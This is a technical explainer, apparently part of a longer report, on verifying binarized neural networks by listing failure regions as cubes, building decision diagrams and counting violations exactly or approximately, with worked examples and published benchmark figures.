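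A second result makes fast exact counting look slightly less likely. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The proofs show that circuits built only from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that is as hard to compute as any counting problem in #P. Ordinary programs can use other operations on bits, so the result doesn't rule out a fast counting algorithm. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the functions in #P can be computed in polynomial time. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

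## Does it help to look only at small changes to one input?

Many verification questions concern only small changes to one image. The allowed inputs then form a Hamming ball, and a complete list can't have more entries than the ball has inputs. With 100 input bits and at most four changes, the ball contains about four million inputs, compared with 2^100 in the whole input space. Cubes hardly shorten the list further unless they are allowed to extend beyond the ball.

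### Violations close to an image

Zhang and colleagues counted such violations exactly with BNNQuanalyst, their program for analysing BNNs with decision diagrams. They used 30 images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels for most networks. One of these networks, P8, has hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons and classifies 71 per cent of test images correctly. An input counts as a violation if P8 gives it a different class from the one it gives the original image, even if P8 misclassifies the original. The original is therefore never a violation.

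For r = 2, the ball contains the original, 100 inputs with one change and 4,950 with two, or 5,051 in total.

| Radius r | Inputs in the ball | Violating inputs (average) | Share of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 884 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 166,751 | 36,490 | 21.9% |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 1,093,783 | 26.8% |

Allowing a fourth change multiplies the number of violations by 30. P8 is fragile. In a separate test on ten images, changing one well-chosen pixel changed its classification of five images, and changing two pixels did so for the other five. For P12, a deeper network that takes all 784 pixels as input, the classification of nine of the ten images stayed the same under any two pixel changes.

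The published averages for P12 are misleading because they include only the cases that a second counting program also finished. The average of zero violations at r = 4 comes from only three images. For P8, that program finished all 30 images at every radius, so the rows of the table are comparable.

### Why ordinary cubes hardly shorten the list

The bound below and the worked example later in this section are new calculations and do not come from a published paper.

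A cube that lies wholly inside the ball contains at most one input at distance exactly r from the original:

1. Suppose the cube fixes a pixels to changed values and leaves f pixels free. All other pixels keep their original values.
2. The input that also changes all f free pixels has distance a + f from the original. It lies in the ball, so a + f is at most r.
3. Every other input in the cube leaves at least one free pixel unchanged. Its distance is less than a + f, and therefore less than r.

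For example, with r = 4, a cube can fix one changed pixel and leave three free. It contains eight inputs, but only the one that changes all three free pixels has distance 4.

Two violating inputs at distance exactly r therefore never share a cube, even if cubes in the list may overlap. For P8 at r = 4, there are on average 1,093,783 − 36,490 = 1,057,293 such inputs, so a complete list needs at least that many cubes. Shortening removes at most 3.3 per cent of the entries at r = 4 and at most 2.4 per cent at r = 3. P7, a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, has 996,677 violating inputs on average at r = 4, and its list needs at least 961,090 cubes.

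The saving is so small because nearly all of a ball's inputs lie at its edge. With 100 pixels and r = 4, 96 per cent of the inputs have exactly four changes. With 784 pixels the share is 99.5 per cent, so larger images probably make the problem worse.

The cubes are also small. A violating cube must fix at least one changed pixel, because otherwise it would contain the original image. At r = 4 this leaves at most three free pixels, so each cube fixes at least 97 of the 100 pixels and covers at most eight inputs.

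### Cubes relative to the ball

Ordinary shortening keeps a literal if removing it would let in any input outside the ball, even though those inputs are irrelevant. Shortening against the formula "inside the ball and the property holds" avoids this. The solver can then remove a literal whenever the larger cube contains no input inside the ball that satisfies the property. The result is a cube relative to the ball, meaning that all its members inside the ball violate the property, while those outside may or may not.

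The enumeration loop still works with such cubes. The blocking clause also excludes some inputs outside the ball, but the violation formula already excludes those.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, developed the general theory of classifier explanations. They treat a classifier as a function that is undefined outside its domain. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "A and not B" can be shortened to "A".

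Let D stand for "the input is in the domain" and V for "the network gives the unwanted output". There are three formulas whose prime cubes one could list:

- D ∧ V gives cubes that lie wholly inside the domain.
- V alone gives cubes that are correct on the whole input space, whatever the domain.
- D → V, which is also true everywhere outside the domain, gives cubes relative to the domain.

Each formula in this list is true on at least as many inputs as the one before it. Gorji and Rubin prove that every prime cube of a stricter formula lies inside some prime cube of a looser one, so the first formula gives the longest cubes and the third gives the shortest.

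They tested this on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. The data had five categorical variables, such as age group, with one bit per category. The domain required exactly one true bit for each variable. For one patient, the cube for D ∧ V fixed all 25 bits, since changing any single bit gives an impossible patient. The cube for V had four literals, and the shortest cube for D → V had three. They experimented only on decision trees and left neural networks to future work.

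Relative cubes have a drawback, which is that fewer literals no longer mean more coverage. The patient also had a relative cube with four literals, and it applied to more possible patients than the one with three. The shorter cube required the patient to be in one particular age group, while the longer one only ruled out two age groups. In a Hamming ball, a cube that fixes a changed pixels and leaves f pixels free covers

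1 + f + C(f, 2) + … + C(f, r − a)

inputs of the ball, because only r − a further changes are allowed.

Taking the domain into account can also increase the number of prime cubes. For one noughts-and-crosses board, Gorji and Rubin found eight prime cubes when they ignored the domain, 11 when the domain ruled out two marks on one square, and 46 when it also required the players to take turns. A complete list doesn't need all of them. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) compares cubes by the inputs they cover inside the domain and discards those that another cube makes redundant, which greatly reduces their number.

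### An example with 50 harmful and 50 helpful pixels

Suppose all 100 pixels of the original image are 0, and the property fails when this neuron fires:

y = [x1 + … + x50 + ¬x51 + … + ¬x100 ≥ 52]

For the original image, 50 of the literals are true, so the neuron doesn't fire. Changing one of the first 50 pixels raises the count by one, so these pixels are harmful. Changing one of the last 50 lowers the count, so these are helpful. The neuron fires when the harmful changes outnumber the helpful ones by at least two. With r = 4, this can happen in four ways:

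| Harmful changes | Helpful changes | Violating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 0 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 0 | 230,300 |
| 3 | 1 | 980,000 |
| Total | – | 1,231,125 |

There are 230,300 + 980,000 = 1,210,300 inputs with four changes. Each needs its own cube if the cubes must stay inside the ball. That number of cubes is also enough, because they can include the inputs with two or three changes.

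A relative cube can fix three harmful changes and leave the other 97 pixels free. Only one more change fits inside the ball. Even if that change is helpful, the harmful changes outnumber it by two, so all 98 inputs that lie in both the cube and the ball are violations. There are 19,600 such cubes, one for each choice of three harmful pixels, and together they cover every violating input with three or four harmful changes.

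The inputs with only two harmful changes need a different kind of cube. One helpful change would make them harmless, so the cube has to fix all 50 helpful pixels at their original values, but it can leave the other 48 harmful pixels free. There are 1,225 of these cubes, which brings the list to 20,825.

No list of relative cubes is shorter. If an input has three harmful changes and one helpful change, undoing any of the harmful changes makes it harmless. Its cube must therefore fix all three, and each set of three needs a separate cube. Similarly, each input with just two harmful changes needs a cube that fixes exactly those two.

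The three formulas of the previous part give very different lists for this neuron:

| Where the cube must be correct | Cubes in the shortest list | Pixels fixed per cube |
|---|---|---|
| It must lie wholly inside the ball | 1,210,300 | 98 or 99 |
| On the whole input space | 981,225 | 52 |
| Only inside the ball | 20,825 | 3 or 52 |

The middle row follows from the bound for one neuron, because 981,225 of the violating inputs have exactly 52 true literals. The relative list is 58 times shorter than the list of cubes confined to the ball. A complete list for this neuron over the whole input space would have about 9 × 10^28 cubes.

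Anyone using the relative list must check the number of changed pixels as well as the cube. An input with three harmful and two helpful changes matches one of the cubes, but it isn't a violation because its five changes put it outside the ball.

### Finding relative cubes with a solver

The formula for the harmless inputs inside the ball is the violation formula with the output condition negated. The solver can then shorten by contradiction as before, but the order in which it assumes the literals matters more.

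Suppose an input has three harmful changes and one helpful change, and the solver assumes the four changed pixels first. Four changes are the maximum, so the ball constraint forces the other 96 pixels to their original values. The neuron then fires, which contradicts the reversed condition. This contradiction depends on at most the four changed pixels, so the solver drops at least 96 literals at once. If it had assumed the unchanged pixels first, it could have ended with a cube of 52 literals.

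The cube with four changed pixels is short, but it covers only one input of the ball, so the deletion loop has to enlarge it. The loop can remove the helpful change, because the three harmful ones are enough for a violation, but it can't remove any of those three. The loop takes four solver calls instead of 100.

Each of these calls is an ordinary robustness query with a smaller radius. If the cube fixes *a* changed pixels, the solver looks for a harmless input with at most *r* − *a* further changes among the free pixels. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the same kind of query to explain why a network's answer stays constant near an input. Its version of the deletion loop works with any robustness checker that can hold chosen input features fixed.

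One of their examples shows that a local explanation can be much shorter. A classifier with three real-valued inputs outputs 1 if x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3. For the input (1, 1, 1), an explanation that is valid everywhere must fix all three values. If the values may change by at most 1 in total, fixing x1 is enough, because 4x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 can't exceed 3.

In their work, the ball is centred on the input that the cube explains. When we list failures, the ball is centred on the original image, and the cube comes from a violating input elsewhere in the ball. The queries are otherwise the same.

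Local explanations are now a common way to handle larger networks. Huang and Marques-Silva report that earlier exact methods could explain only networks with a few tens of neurons. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes explanations restricted to a given distance as trading global validity for speed. Computing one such explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the effect of the number of features. *FAME* (2026) also limits its explanations to a region around the input. These results make it plausible that a solver can find single relative cubes for networks of useful size, but they concern finding one explanation at a time, not listing all of them.

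### What to expect from trained networks

The factor of 58 comes from a neuron chosen to make the calculation easy. No published study seems to have measured how many relative cubes it takes to cover the violations of a trained BNN.

The counts for P8 put only loose limits on the number of relative cubes needed. Every violating cube must fix at least one changed pixel, so at r = 4 it covers at most 161,800 inputs of the ball. Covering the average of 1,093,783 violations therefore takes at least seven relative cubes, and could take about a million.

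A simple experiment would narrow this range. It tests a violating input by undoing each of its changes separately, which takes only four runs of the network for an input with four changes. If every resulting input is harmless, any relative cube that contains the violating input must fix all its changes. No two violating inputs of this kind can share a cube, so their number is a lower bound on the length of the list. Testing a few thousand random violations would give a good estimate of this bound before enumeration starts.

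At the smallest radius with any violations, every violating input depends on all of its changes, because undoing any of them gives an input in a smaller ball, which has no violations. Relative cubes then make the entries much shorter but don't reduce their number. This happens at r = 2 for the five images on which P8 withstands any single change. If most failures at r = 4 also depend on all four changes, the list will have about as many entries as there are violations. Relative cubes greatly reduce the number of entries only when a few changes are enough to cause a failure and most further changes don't undo it.

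### When the free pixels are known in advance

Zhang and colleagues also study regions in which a chosen set of pixels may change and all others keep their original values. Such a region is a cube, so adding the fixed pixels back to a relative cube produces an ordinary one, as with ¬x3 in the running example. The shortest list of relative cubes is therefore the same length as the shortest list of ordinary cubes.

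With 25 free pixels, the region contains 33,554,432 inputs, about eight times as many as the ball with 100 pixels and r = 4. If changing one pixel is enough to cause the failure, a single cube can cover half the region. In the worst case, the list reaches the general limit of 2^(m−1) cubes for m free bits, which is 16,777,216 here.

In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues let the 28 pixels in the top row of P12's input vary. They computed a prime cube for which the network classifies an image of the digit 1 as a 4, whatever values the remaining pixels in that row take.

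A fixed set of pixels is a good model of a sticker or of dirt on a known part of a lens. It doesn't describe scattered sensor faults, which can affect any few pixels. Covering every combination of four pixels out of 100 would take 3,921,225 separate regions, so the Hamming ball is still the more practical domain for such faults.

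## Do decision diagrams or model counting do better than a list?

Lists of failure regions get long partly because many cubes share combinations of bits, which the list repeats each time. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores each shared part once. For a majority vote on 101 bits, a few thousand nodes replace about 2 × 10^29 cubes. Model counting computes only the number of inputs that violate the property, without listing the regions.

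### Violating inputs as paths in a graph

A BDD has one starting node and two leaves, labelled 0 and 1. Every node except the leaves tests one input bit and has two outgoing edges, one for each value of the bit. To look up an input, a program begins at the starting node and follows the edges that match the input's bits until it reaches a leaf. Here, an input that reaches the 1-leaf violates the property. All paths test the bits in the same order, though they may skip some.

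Two rules keep the graph small. If both edges of a node lead to the same place, the test makes no difference and the program removes the node. If two nodes test the same bit and have the same successors, the program merges them. With the order x3, x1, x2, x4, x5, five nodes are enough for the running example:

| Node | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 | 0-leaf |
| x1 | x4 | x2 |
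| x2 | x4 | 1-leaf |
| x4 | 0-leaf | x5 |
| x5 | 0-leaf | 1-leaf |

Three paths lead to the 1-leaf: (¬x3, x1, x2), (¬x3, x1, ¬x2, x4, x5) and (¬x3, ¬x1, x4, x5). They are the three cubes of the disjoint list, and the last two share the nodes for x4 and x5.

A program can count the violations by working upwards from the leaves:

1. From x4, one of the four combinations of x4 and x5 leads to the 1-leaf.
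2. From x2, all four combinations are violations if x2 is 1, and one is if x2 is 0. That makes five.
3. From x1, there are five violations if x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, the path skips x2, which can take either value, so there are two. That makes seven.
4. From x3, only the value 0 leads anywhere, so the total stays at seven.

The work grows with the number of nodes, not the number of paths. If the input bits are independent, the same pass gives a probability of failure. For example, if the guard is open 1 per cent of the time and each other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that the machine starts with the guard open is 0.01 × 7/16, or about 0.44 per cent.

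### Small diagrams for single neurons

Each node in a threshold neuron's diagram records only how many literals have been true and how many false so far. A path ends at the 1-leaf as soon as k literals are true, and at the 0-leaf as soon as n − k + 1 are false. The nodes therefore form a grid, with one node for each combination of 0 to k − 1 true literals and 0 to n − k false literals, or k(n − k + 1) nodes in total. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang and colleagues introduced a fast way to build this grid, starting from the leaves.

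| Neuron | Nodes, without the leaves | Cubes in the shortest list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits, threshold 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 21 bits, threshold 11 | 121 | 352,716 |
| 101 bits, threshold 51 | 2,601 | about 2 × 10^29 |

The diagram has as many paths to the 1-leaf as the disjoint list has cubes, so writing out the regions still means listing 2 × 10^29 of them. The same is true of the more general graphs from which D4 with ModelGraph reads its cubes.

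A list can also be much shorter than a diagram. In the variant of the running example with 20 neurons that each fire on their own pair of bits, the failures fit into 20 cubes. A BDD that tests the two bits of each pair one after the other has 40 nodes. If it tests the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits, it needs 2,097,150 nodes, because every combination of the first 20 bits leads to a different set of violations. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general. For images, Zhang and colleagues order the pixels row by row.

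### Learning the diagram or building it block by block

A program can learn the diagram of a whole network by trial and error. It proposes a diagram, and a SAT solver searches the region for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. If there is one, some node merges cases that the network treats differently. The program finds that node by running the network on further inputs, splits it, and runs the solver again. The diagram is finished when the solver proves that no disagreement is left. According to Zhang and colleagues, a diagram with n nodes takes n solver calls and about 6n² tests of single inputs.

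Their own program, BNNQuanalyst, uses the structure of the network instead:

1. It builds a diagram of the allowed inputs. A Hamming ball is a threshold constraint, so with 784 pixels and r = 4 this takes only 3,900 nodes.
2. It builds the grid of each neuron in the first block, adds a variable for the neuron's output, and joins the grids into one diagram. This diagram links each allowed input to the outputs of the block.
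3. It removes the input variables from a copy of the diagram, which leaves the combinations of outputs that can actually occur.
4. It builds the next block for those combinations only, joins it to the diagram so far, and removes the variables in between.
5. After the last block, it has one diagram per class, which contains the inputs that the network assigns to that class.

In the running example, 16 inputs have x3 = 0. The hidden neurons h1 and h2 both output 0 for nine of them. Only h1 fires for three, only h2 for another three, and both fire for one. The output neuron fires when at least one hidden neuron fires, so the final diagram contains 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 inputs.

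Step 3 makes the method practical. A block of 50 neurons has 2^50 output patterns, but the 5,051 inputs in a ball with 100 pixels and r = 2 can produce at most 5,051 of them. For the digit classifier P8, BNNQuanalyst took 0.42 seconds on such a ball with this step and more than eight hours without it. How the program joins the neurons matters less. Joining them in halves rather than one at a time cut the time for the larger network P9 from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds at r = 4.

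Zhang and colleagues compared both approaches on a network with 64 input pixels and five hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights. They tested inputs within distance r of a drawing of a smiling face, which the network classifies as a zero. At r = 5, the learning method took about seven hours to produce a diagram with 12,297 nodes, while BNNQuanalyst built one of similar size in 0.09 seconds. At r = 6, the learning method exceeded the eight-hour limit. BNNQuanalyst took half a second at r = 7.

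### Where the diagrams become too large

Over the whole input space, the direct method works only for very small networks:

| Network | Input bits | Neurons per hidden layer | Nodes for all ten classes | Time with 39 parallel workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 16 | 25, 20 | 16,834 | 0.26 seconds |
| P2 | 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 19,535 | 0.96 seconds |
| P3 | 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 5,071,376 | 13 seconds |
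| P4 | 36 | 15, 10 | 153,448,311 | 111 seconds |
| P5 | 64 | 10 | – | over 8 hours |

The four networks whose runs finished are toy networks that classify at most 34 per cent of test digits correctly. The run on P5 failed even though that network has only one hidden layer of ten neurons.

The size of a single neuron's grid is a poor guide to the size of a network's diagram, because the joint diagram has to track every neuron's count at once. After 32 of P5's 64 inputs, each of its ten neurons can have any of 33 counts. That allows up to 33^10 combinations, far more than the 4.3 billion ways to set 32 bits, so in the worst case hardly any two partial inputs share a node. P5's final diagrams might still be much smaller than the intermediate ones, since only the class matters at the end, but the program has to build the intermediate ones first.

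In small Hamming balls the diagrams fit into memory, but they save little space. Zhang and colleagues report the size of the diagram for the inputs that keep the original class. For P8, the averages over 30 images are:

| Radius r | Inputs that keep the class | Nodes | Inputs per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,167 | 2,022 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 130,261 | 40,139 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2,994,193 | 679,148 | 4.4 |

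By a rough calculation, the diagram at r = 4 saves only about half the space of a plain list of the inputs. The list takes about 12 megabytes, since four bytes are enough to record which of the 100 pixels an input changes. The diagram takes about 6 megabytes, since each node needs at least nine bytes, one for the bit it tests and four for each successor. A plain list of just the 1,093,783 violating inputs would take 4.4 megabytes. Their diagrams probably have about as many nodes as the one in the table, so the list is probably smaller.

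Compression is much better where the network behaves regularly. For three images, P12 has no violations at r = 4, so the diagram of the inputs that keep the class is the diagram of the whole ball. It describes 15.7 billion inputs with 3,901 nodes, counting a leaf.

The width of the layers affects the time and memory needed more than their number. P11 and P12 both take 784-pixel inputs. For P11, which has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, BNNQuanalyst finished at r = 5 for only two of ten images within eight hours and 256 gigabytes of memory. For P12, which has four layers of 50 neurons, it finished for all ten images in an average of 272 seconds. Across 12 networks with ten images each, it completed 119 of 120 diagrams at r = 4 and 95 at r = 5.

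It did better when a fixed set of 25 pixels could change. It completed all 120 diagrams, although each region contained more than 33 million inputs. P12 took 31 seconds on average. A solver that lists failures in such a region may have to find millions of cubes, so a BDD is probably the better choice for this kind of question.

### Estimating the count with parity constraints

NPAQ, a program by Baluta and colleagues, estimates the number of violations from a small random share of them. It uses the approximate counter ApproxMC, which adds random parity constraints to the violation formula. Each constraint requires the number of 1s among certain input bits to be odd or requires it to be even. ApproxMC includes each input bit in a constraint with probability one half, so each constraint removes about half of the violating inputs.

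The counter adds constraints until few enough violations remain for a short enumeration loop to list them all. The loop distinguishes violations only by their input bits, because NPAQ's encoding leaves some auxiliary variables free. If s violations remain after m constraints, the estimate is s × 2^m. The counter repeats this with new constraints and takes the median estimate.

In the running example, suppose the constraint requires exactly one of x1 and x4 to be 1. Four of the seven violations satisfy it (11000, 11001, 00011 and 01011), so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8. If a second constraint requires exactly one of x2 and x5 to be 1, only 11000 and 00011 remain, and the estimate is again 2 × 4 = 8.

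The user chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ. If N is the true number of violations, the estimate c satisfies

N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For a million violations, the estimate then lies between about 556,000 and 1.8 million in at least four runs out of five.

None of these methods is necessary when failures are common. About 26.8 per cent of the inputs in P8's ball at r = 4 are violations, and running the network on 1,000 random inputs from the ball would usually estimate this share to within three percentage points. Sampling is impractical when failures are rare. If one input in 2^40 fails, finding a failure takes about a trillion runs on average, whereas a SAT solver can search for one directly.

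Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 1,056 formulas from 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. It returned an estimate for 97.1 per cent of them within 24 hours per formula, and the time hardly depended on the number of solutions. Some queries had 66 or 96 free input bits, far more than BNNQuanalyst handled over a whole input space. On three fairness queries, lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 for greater precision took about 16 times as long and changed the estimates by at most about 10 per cent.

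Their results also show that a count over all inputs can be a poor guide to how a network behaves on real images. In one network with a planted trigger pattern, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen class on 77.7 per cent of test images, but on only an estimated 0.19 per cent of all 2^96 images that contain it. Nearly all of those 2^96 images look like noise, unlike the images that a camera would deliver.

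### Exact diagrams against estimates

Zhang and colleagues ran both programs on 360 robustness queries, covering four networks, 30 images and three radii. BNNQuanalyst answered all of them exactly. NPAQ reached the eight-hour time limit on 66. On the other 294, its estimates were within 20 per cent of the true count, much closer than its guarantee requires.

With 39 workers, BNNQuanalyst was on average between 106 and 684 times faster, depending on the network and radius. Its times without parallel processing give a better idea of the methods themselves. For P7, which has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, they are:

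| Radius r | NPAQ | BNNQuanalyst, sequential | BNNQuanalyst, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 317 seconds | 0.79 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 3 | 1,143 seconds | 22 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 4 | 4,090 seconds | 707 seconds | 38 seconds |

Each additional change multiplies NPAQ's time by about 3.6 and the sequential BDD time by about 30. If this continues, the two take about the same time at r = 5, and NPAQ is faster for larger r. BDDs are therefore the better tool for small balls.

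Combining decision diagrams with model counting rarely helps. When Zhang and colleagues tried to build BDDs from NPAQ's formulas, every attempt ran out of time, because the formulas had between 338,000 and 5.8 million variables. Translating finished BDDs into clauses sped up counting for P7 and P9 at r = 2, but in every other case counting became slower or the attempt failed. At r = 4, translating P8's diagram for one image produced 69 million clauses, and the counter ran out of time on them, although it had needed only 46 minutes for the original formula.

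### Counts that come with a proof

Yang and colleagues made approximate counting faster by giving the solver each neuron as a single constraint. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, combines clauses, neurons and parity constraints. A random parity constraint on 100 pixels includes about 50 of them, so writing it as clauses without auxiliary variables would take about 2^49. The solver instead treats the parity constraints as a system of linear equations and simplifies them by elimination.

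They used 960 robustness queries from the NPAQ benchmark and gave each counter 5,000 seconds per query:

| Counter | How it represents neurons | Result | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak | clauses | exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC | clauses | estimate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | linear inequalities | estimate | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | single constraints | estimate | 868 |

PBCount, an exact counter for linear inequalities, solved none of the instances. The comparison doesn't include decision diagrams, so it is unclear whether BNNQuanalyst, which uses them, would still perform best in small balls.

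A version of the counter also writes a certificate recording how many parity constraints it added and which violations it then found. A separate program checks these violations and requires a proof from the SAT solver that no others remained. The error guarantee also has a computer-checked proof. A certificate can't rule out an unlucky choice of random constraints, so with δ = 0.2, a certified estimate may still miss the promised range in up to one run in five.

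The new programs produced and checked certificates for 827 of the 960 counts, or 86 per cent. The older version, which works with clauses, estimated 663 counts, but its checker confirmed only 41, or 4 per cent of the 960. Its certificates are very large because they have to record the value of every auxiliary variable. On the queries that both versions certified, the new one was 218 times faster on average. There were at most 41 such queries, probably among the easier ones, so the factor may be quite different for hard queries.

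For yes-or-no answers, Yang and colleagues compared three combinations of a solver and a proof checker on the 125 queries without a violating input:

| Solver | How it represents neurons | Queries solved | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | single constraints | 125 | 124 |

The new method certified 99 per cent of these answers, compared with 62 per cent for the best alternative. On the queries that both certified, it was 9 times faster than the clause-based method and 18 times faster than the one based on linear inequalities. The gain was smaller over Jia and Rinard's solver, which also handles neurons directly but writes no proofs. Both solvers answered all 960 yes-or-no queries. The new one took at most 75 seconds per query and the older one at most 309.

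The bug the proofs exposed would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. When a neuron's output was 0, the solver rewrote its constraint with negated literals but kept watching the old ones. It then inferred wrong values for other bits.

### Which questions each form can answer

| Question | List of cubes | BDD | Approximate counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this input a violation? | compare it with the cubes | at most one test per bit | no answer |
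| How many violations are there? | add the sizes of disjoint cubes | exact, in one pass over the nodes | estimate within a chosen factor |
| Which bits do all violations share? | compare the cubes | read from the diagram | no answer |
| Which regions fail? | read from the list | one path per disjoint cube | no answer |
| Main cost | at least one solver call per cube | memory during construction | repeated solver calls |

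Checking a single input is hardly a reason to build a list or a diagram, because running the network answers the question too.

The bits that all violations share are more useful. If every violation has x3 = 0, as in the running example, closing the guard prevents all of them. Zhang and colleagues read such features from their diagrams. For an image of an 8, they took all the inputs within r = 4 that were misclassified as a 4 and found the pixels on which those inputs agree. A SAT solver can find shared bits without a diagram. It takes one violating input and, for each bit, checks whether another violation has the opposite value. This takes at most one further call per bit, or 784 for a 784-pixel image, even if a complete list would have billions of entries.

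BNNQuanalyst builds a separate diagram for each class, so it can also count the violations for each wrong answer, which is useful if some confusions are more dangerous than others. On the ten images that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, P12 misclassified digits only as 3, 4 or 9 within r = 4. The program can also reuse a finished diagram for a different radius. For a smaller radius, it intersects the diagram with the smaller ball. For a larger one, it builds a diagram for only the additional inputs. This showed that P12 tolerates any single change to one image of a 7, but not every pair of changes. It tolerates any six changes to an image of a 6.

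A single count gives the number of violations but not their locations, which repeated counts can narrow down. In the running example, five violations have x1 = 1 and two have x1 = 0. Four of the five have x2 = 1, and these are all the inputs with x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, so these three values form a complete failure region. With exact counts, a program can keep splitting the input space until each part contains either no violations or only violations. The parts with only violations are then a list of disjoint cubes, each of which has taken at least one count. Estimates don't allow a program to do this reliably, because an estimate that may be off by a factor of 1.8 doesn't distinguish a region full of violations from one in which a third of the inputs are harmless.

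## What can a complete or unfinished list be used for?

Listing every failure region of a large network may take too long to finish. If the user stops the solver early, the cubes found so far are still correct, because the solver proved that each one contains only violations before recording it. But the unfinished list doesn't show how many violations lie outside its cubes, which could be none or most of them.

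### How much an unfinished list covers

If the cubes are disjoint, the coverage of a list is the sum of the cubes' sizes divided by the total number of violations. In the running example, coverage rises from 4/7 after the first cube to 6/7 after the second.

The total number of violations has to come from another method, such as a decision diagram or an approximate counter. If the counter may be wrong by a factor of 1.8, the coverage may be wrong by the same factor, so after the first cube the user could get any value between 32 and 103 per cent. When failures are common, it is easier to run the network on random inputs, collect 1,000 violations and check how many of them the list contains. This usually gives the coverage to within about three percentage points, and it also works when the listed regions overlap.

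Coverage counts all violating inputs equally. If x1 is rarely on in practice, the first cube contains 57 per cent of the violating inputs but almost none of the failures that will happen.

### Why the first regions can be misleading

The solver's search order determines which violations appear in an unfinished list, so they aren't a random sample. With chronological backtracking, the solver may search every input with x1 = 1 before it tries x1 = 0. For the majority vote on 101 bits, the first billion cubes would then all have the first 43 bits set to 1 and would cover less than one in four trillion of the violations. A reader might conclude that those 43 bits cause the failures, although all 101 bits have the same influence.

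A solver with blocking clauses can move more freely through the search space, but many solvers first try each variable's previous value, so successive violations tend to be similar.

Random parity constraints, which approximate counters use, reduce this bias. They leave a small, nearly random sample of the violations, and the solver can take one and shorten it. A random violation is more likely to lie in a large region than a small one, so large regions tend to enter the list early.

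The hitting-set method can also be used to search for large cubes directly, by extending it from one input to the whole input space. This produces the shortest cubes first, but each may take many solver calls. If every new cube covers as many unlisted violations as possible, the list always covers at least 63 per cent of what the best list of the same length could cover, by a standard result on covering problems.

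*A Unifying PREiMage APproximation Framework for Neural Networks* applies a similar idea to networks with continuous inputs. Its program, PREMAP, repeatedly splits the input region to cover as much volume as possible, and the user can stop it at any time.

A better order can't help much if no large cubes exist. In the 101-bit vote, there are 2^100 violations and the largest cubes contain 2^50 each, so even a billion of these cubes would cover fewer than one in a million of the violations.

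### What each use requires

| Use | Complete list | Disjoint cubes | Short cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting inputs at run time | needed, or some failures get through | not needed | save memory |
| Patching the network | needed to remove every failure | not needed | keep the patch small |
| Retraining | not needed, but the examples should be varied | help to draw examples evenly | give many examples each |
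| Finding a shared cause | needed to show that all failures share a bit | harmful, because they add irrelevant bits | needed |
| Evidence for a safety case | needed to pass a network, not to reject one | needed to add up probabilities | not needed |

### Rejecting dangerous inputs at run time

A device can check each input against the list and refuse to act if the input matches a cube. This never rejects a harmless input, but the device will still act on any violating input that the list doesn't cover. With only the first cube of the running example, the machine would still start on three of the seven violating inputs.

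A simpler check can often replace the list. For the guard rule, the device can run the network and ignore the start signal whenever x3 is 0. A list is more useful when the device can't check the rule directly. Suppose a small BNN has to agree with a larger network that doesn't fit on the device. With a complete list of disagreements, the device can use the small network's answer for inputs outside the listed cubes and send inputs inside them to a server. For 784 input bits, each cube takes 196 bytes, half to mark which bits it fixes and half for their values. A million cubes would take 196 megabytes, too much for many embedded devices.

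A list can also help a system avoid failures. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) tried this with robots steered by a real-valued network. They recorded the situations in which the network made unsafe moves during training, then listed the unsafe regions around each one. While the robot drives, a controller changes the network's commands as little as possible to keep the robot away from those regions and from any obstacles it detects.

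On a real wheeled robot, the collision rate fell from 24.9 per cent to zero, and the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent. These are averages over ten runs with three trained networks. It is hard to tell how much the list contributed, because the controller also avoids obstacles that the sensors detect, and the experiments only compare the full system with the network alone. As printed, the formula for the safety distance requires more clearance from obstacles the further the robot is from a listed region, which seems to be the wrong way round.

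### Patching and retraining

A cube is easy to turn into a neuron. The cube (¬x3, x1, x2) becomes c1 = [¬x3 + x1 + x2 ≥ 3], and (¬x3, x4, x5) becomes c2 in the same way. A new output neuron, y′ = [y + ¬c1 + ¬c2 ≥ 3], fires only if the old output is 1 and the input lies in neither cube. This removes all seven violations and changes no other output. A patch built from an incomplete list removes only the listed violations, and a list of a million cubes adds a million neurons.

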